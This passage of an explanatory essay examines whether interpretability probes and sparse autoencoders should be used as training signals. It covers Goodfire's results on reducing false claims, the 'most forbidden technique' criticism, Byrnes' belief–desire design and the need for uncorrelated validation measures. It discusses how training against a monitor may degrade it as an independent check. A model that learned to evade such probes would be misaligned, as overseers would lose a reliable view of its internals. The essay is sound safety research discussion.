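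On 999 test prompts, the full system made 58% fewer false claims. Only about 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from corrections inserted into a text making the rest of it more accurate, and about 12.5 came from the corrections themselves. With the same monitoring and corrections, the untrained model's false claims fell by roughly 31% in total.

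Goodfire also reports that the original probes worked equally well on the trained model. This is evidence that a tool can still work after being used in training, but it comes from the company's own test of one property in one model. The task also favoured this result, because the model could earn a good reward by admitting that it was unsure. The experiment did not test whether training made any feature easier to recover, since the probes could already detect the relevant information before training.

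Critics want to keep interpretability tools out of training so that the tools remain an independent check. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) quotes two such critics, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz calls training on these tools "the most forbidden technique" and recommends training only on a model's final outputs. Byrnes agrees that the straightforward version is almost certainly a bad idea for language models, but he defends research on a brain-inspired design with separate parts for beliefs and desires. A tool reads the beliefs, and the resulting reward directly updates only the desires. Language models have no such separation, and Byrnes thinks that even the brain-inspired design may fail for less direct reasons.

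*The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems*, a post from March 2026, argues that researchers will need tools of this kind in training because good outputs do not reveal the process that produced them. It ranks four ways of using a probe by how much they are likely to damage it. The order, from most to least damaging, is sending gradients through the probe, using its score as a reward, reading a frozen copy, and Byrnes' separation. The ranking is plausible, but no experiment has compared all four.

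The debate revived in July 2026, when Goodfire announced Silico, a training platform that can use probes as rewards. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, written in response, argues that all alignment training relies on imperfect measures and that no type of measure should be off limits in principle. Its main condition is that researchers validate with other measures that are not correlated with the one they train on, though it acknowledges that this correlation is hard to assess.

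Goodfire makes a similar proposal, to use fast tools such as SAEs during training and reserve slower, more thorough ones for the final test. This answers part of the criticism, but the essay concedes that the tools may share assumptions about how networks represent information. If both the training and test tools wrongly assume that features are sparse and linear, they could miss the same things. The critics' rule has a drawback too, since it would prevent researchers from using information about a model's internals to correct it. The strength of the case for keeping the tools out of training depends on how reliable they are as tests, which is also uncertain.

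The condition about uncorrelated measures also applies to geometric penalties. If training lowers the coherence μ, a lower frame potential or higher feature capacity adds little evidence that the network is easier to understand, because both depend on the same inner products as μ. An SAE is a somewhat more independent check, though it also assumes sparse, linear features. A better test is whether people can use the recovered features to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed, as Gao and colleagues did with long lists.
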